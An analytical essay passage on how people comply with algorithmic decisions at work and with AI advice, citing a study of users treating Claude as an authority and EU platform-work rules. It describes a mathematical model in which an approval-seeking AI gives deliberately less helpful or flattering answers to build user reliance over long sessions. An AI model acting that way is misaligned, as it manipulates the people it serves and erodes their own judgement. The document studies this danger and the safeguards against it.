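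Suppose a company has 100 managers with 50 workers each, and any order has a 5% chance of being mistaken. On average, five managers give a mistaken order to a total of 250 workers, and 175 obey if the compliance rate is 70%. Now suppose software gives all 5,000 workers the same order and is wrong equally often. If only half the workers obey, an average of 125 follow a mistaken order, which is fewer than with managers. But each time the software is wrong, 2,500 workers follow the mistaken order, about 14 times the average with managers.

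People can go along with a wrong decision because they don't notice that it is wrong or because they are afraid to refuse. The drone task is evidence that people can fail to notice, since participants often gave up correct answers when a robot that was guessing disagreed with them. The evidence of fear comes from research in a dozen countries, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These interviews don't show how common this is. Even if accepting such a ride is a driver's best choice, it still hides the danger from the platform.

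The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. To test it, researchers would have to compare how quickly organisations correct similar errors when most people comply and when many refuse. A simple calculation suggests that the premise is too strong for widespread errors. If n people suffer an error and each independently has a chance r of contesting it, the chance that at least one does so is

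1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If only one person in 1,000 would contest an error, the chance that anyone contests it is 2% when it affects 20 people and 99% when it affects 5,000. Compliance can therefore hide errors that affect few people much more easily than errors that affect many, unless a threat frightens everyone into silence at once.

A challenge also has to reach somebody willing to act on it. Complaints in Fresno did, whereas successful challenges to Robodebt changed only individual cases. Fresno's residents were obeying the watering rules more than before, so people can comply with a system and still help to end it.

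### Submission to an AI that cannot punish

Some people hand their judgement over to an AI even when it has no power over them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude could refuse a request, but it did not control anyone's pay, job or benefits.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of three dangers: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or take over important personal decisions. It also rated "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as an authority over them.

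More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would meet it for every human rating except "severe".

Severe cases were rare. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the four researchers, gives these rates:

| What the model rated as severe | Frequency |
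|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to take over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to take over decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |

Users who projected authority onto Claude called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions, and in some cases asked it to command or punish them. The true rate of submission may well be lower than 1 in 3,900, because the measure also included other kinds of conversation. When the researchers grouped 539 conversations by the role Claude played, the most common role was an expert or mentor. The next most common was the reverse of submission, with users making Claude call *them* "Master". Some of the other conversations were role play.

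These rates also count conversations rather than people. If everyone had ten conversations that week, the same rate could mean that one user in 390 submitted once or that one in 3,900 submitted in all ten.

Users had apparently acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values in about 1 in 5,600 conversations. They typically sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think they missed many cases, because people who regret following advice may not go back and tell the chatbot. Signs of actual harm were more common where users treated Claude as an authority, but this is only a correlation, and people in distress may be more likely both to treat Claude that way and to come to harm.

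Users' feedback gives some support to the fourth premise. Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm, and less than average only when they showed signs of regretting what they had done. Those who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still tended to approve, and people who don't realise they have been misled can't warn others.

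The study gives a rough idea of how often people voluntarily submit to an AI. As Anthropic points out, users mostly asked for Claude's direction rather than having it imposed on them. The study is a poor guide to workplaces where software sets people's pay. A picker who takes the detour to save her bonus has no reason to call the software "Master", so a search for submissive language would miss her.

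### How advice can turn into control

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's reliance on Claude grew over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to work out what could happen if it did. A person makes a series of choices with an AI advising her. In each round she follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance in the next round is

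(1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

where η is how much the AI's latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A driver who gradually stops checking her navigation app's directions has a rising ε, even though she still chooses the destination.

The AI in the model earns approval from its user, whose approval rises with her reliance on it. In each round, it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery. In Oberman's example, building reliance immediately reduces the AI's approval by 0.1 units. It also raises the user's reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Approval in each round counts 5% less to the AI than approval in the round before.

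In a 15-round session, the AI gains about 0.097 units from the 14 later rounds, which is less than it gives up to build reliance. In a 16-round session, it gains about 0.102 units from the 15 later rounds, which makes building reliance worthwhile. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the formulas imply that the AI will keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time. The exact numbers depend on invented values, but an AI that is harmless in short sessions can be manipulative in long ones without any change in its goals.

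A check at launch therefore offers little protection, because the user's reliance can grow afterwards. A lasting cap on reliance limits how much control she can lose from then on. Resetting her reliance after short enough sessions removes the AI's incentive to build it. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice she has already followed.

The model's main assumption is that the AI's own messages determine how reliance grows. It also assumes that the AI can recommend anything the user could have done herself, which Oberman calls "echo". This ensures that gaining influence never reduces the AI's options. Finally, the model assumes that the user's own plans don't depend on the advice. This excludes a driver who infers from an odd instruction that there is traffic ahead and finds her own way around it.

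The formula for reliance also has no term for bad results, so a user who follows terrible advice loses no more trust than one who follows good advice. Real people may be less likely to become reliant, since Naito and Shirado's participants gave up the dollar less often once they had seen what it cost them.

Oberman's AI can't punish anyone. If it could, it wouldn't need to build reliance first. In his example, the user gets 1 unit of value from a hard task she cares about and nothing from the easy task the AI recommends. If choosing the hard task carried a 60% chance of a 2-unit penalty, it would be worth −0.2 on average, so she would switch to the easy task in the first round, without trusting the AI at all. At a 30% chance, the hard task would be worth 0.4 on average. She would keep choosing it, but she would lose an average of 0.6 units a round compared with having no AI, whereas someone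 who never follows the AI in the original model loses nothing.

Penalties would also weaken the protections. Resetting the user's reliance between sessions wouldn't remove the fine for ignoring the AI, and a cap on reliance wouldn't limit compliance that came from fear. An AI that seeks approval would have good reason not to fine people, since they seldom approve of it. The greater danger would be a system whose owner rewards it for users' compliance or for the fines it collects.

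### Reasons to expect less deference

People tend to be more willing to exploit a machine than a human partner, and to feel less guilty about it, according to experiments reviewed by Yasseri and colleagues. In one of these, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), people repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. The researchers varied whether the partner was a human or a bot and, separately, whether participants thought it was a human or a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

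At work, the same attitude could lead to retaliation. A warehouse picker who wouldn't lie to her manager might falsely report a blocked aisle to software that had docked her pay unfairly. This would limit the software's control over her, but it could also hide the bad rule, because the company's records would show only a blocked aisle. Open retaliation, such as a strike or a flood of complaints, is more likely to get the rule changed.

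Compliance can also be good, since many rules are worth enforcing. Software that treats everyone alike prevents managers from favouring some workers. Workers can also learn what it punishes, so fewer of them should over-comply because they mistakenly fear a fine.

But a bad rule does more harm when it is enforced consistently. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in which a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A human scheduler who knew that a rider had been in hospital could have made an exception.

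### Safeguards that change who controls the penalty

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract. Even then, people must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

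If a human actually decides before the penalty takes effect, the software no longer controls the consequence, so the first premise fails. If a human steps in only afterwards, people still have a way to resist, which weakens the fourth premise. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a manager could approve whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

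Chen and colleagues found that even token review made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but their experiments only partly test this safeguard. They didn't measure whether people contested more often or whether reviewers caught mistakes. If people contest a penalty less when it seems fair, token review could leave more of the software's errors uncorrected.

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive is stricter. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. This addresses the first premise, but only for severe penalties, so software could still send a courier slightly worse orders. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, which matters because a reviewer who handled 200 cases in an eight-hour day would have only 2.4 minutes for each.

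The directive also protects people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including overriding its decisions. This addresses the problem in the Kremer experiment, where managers cut the bonuses of people who overrode an AI. The directive gives workers similar protection when they complain, and it requires platforms to give them a private way to contact each other. Couriers who can talk to each other are more likely to discover that the same error has affected all of them, so these rules are relevant to the fourth premise.

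Most of this is not yet in force. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed the deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country acts, a courier there generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private platform. Regulators have other powers, and in August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

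The new laws are too recent to show whether the directive works. Because some countries are adopting the rules later than others, researchers could compare how often platforms close accounts, and how often they reverse those closures, in early and late adopters. But the directive changes many things at once, so this comparison couldn't show which of its rules caused any difference.

One of those rules requires platforms to give a courier written reasons for suspending or closing his account by the day the decision takes effect. He can also discuss the decision with a contact person. This mainly weakens the third premise, because people are less likely to accept a mistake that they can see. A courier who reads that he missed a delivery on 4 March can check whether he was working that day, but he can't check a reason as vague as "unusual activity".

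Reasons can also persuade people to accept a penalty they should contest. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider AI judges fairer when they can understand the decisions, but this doesn't show that people get better at spotting wrong decisions. Yasseri and colleagues recommend judging explanations by how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. To apply this to penalties, researchers could give people deserved and undeserved fines, with and without reasons, and count how many of each they contest. Good reasons should increase challenges only to the undeserved fines.

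Pausing a penalty during an appeal addresses fear more directly. Under the directive, a platform must answer a request for review within two weeks, but the rules on review and redress don't pause the penalty. A suspended courier who earns £300 a week could lose £600 while he waits, even if he is certain to win. The platform may have to compensate him later, but his rent may be due before then. Without compensation, he would be better off accepting an order that costs him £3 whenever refusing it added more than a one in 200 chance of such a suspension. If he could keep working during the appeal, he would lose little from a wrongful suspension beyond the effort of contesting it.

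Pausing penalties therefore weakens the third premise for people who know that the system is wrong but are afraid to refuse. But it also gives people who deserve their penalty a reason to appeal, since an appeal would let the courier earn another £600 whether or not he had broken the rules. It could also leave a dangerous driver on the road. The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a pause for disputed debts, where delay puts nobody in physical danger.

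A platform could test the idea by excluding safety cases, pausing penalties for a random half of the other workers who appeal, and announcing in advance which workers would qualify. If those workers refused more bad orders and won more appeals, fear of losing income had probably been stopping the others from refusing or appealing. If they filed many more appeals but won no more of them, the pause would mostly have helped people who deserved their penalties.
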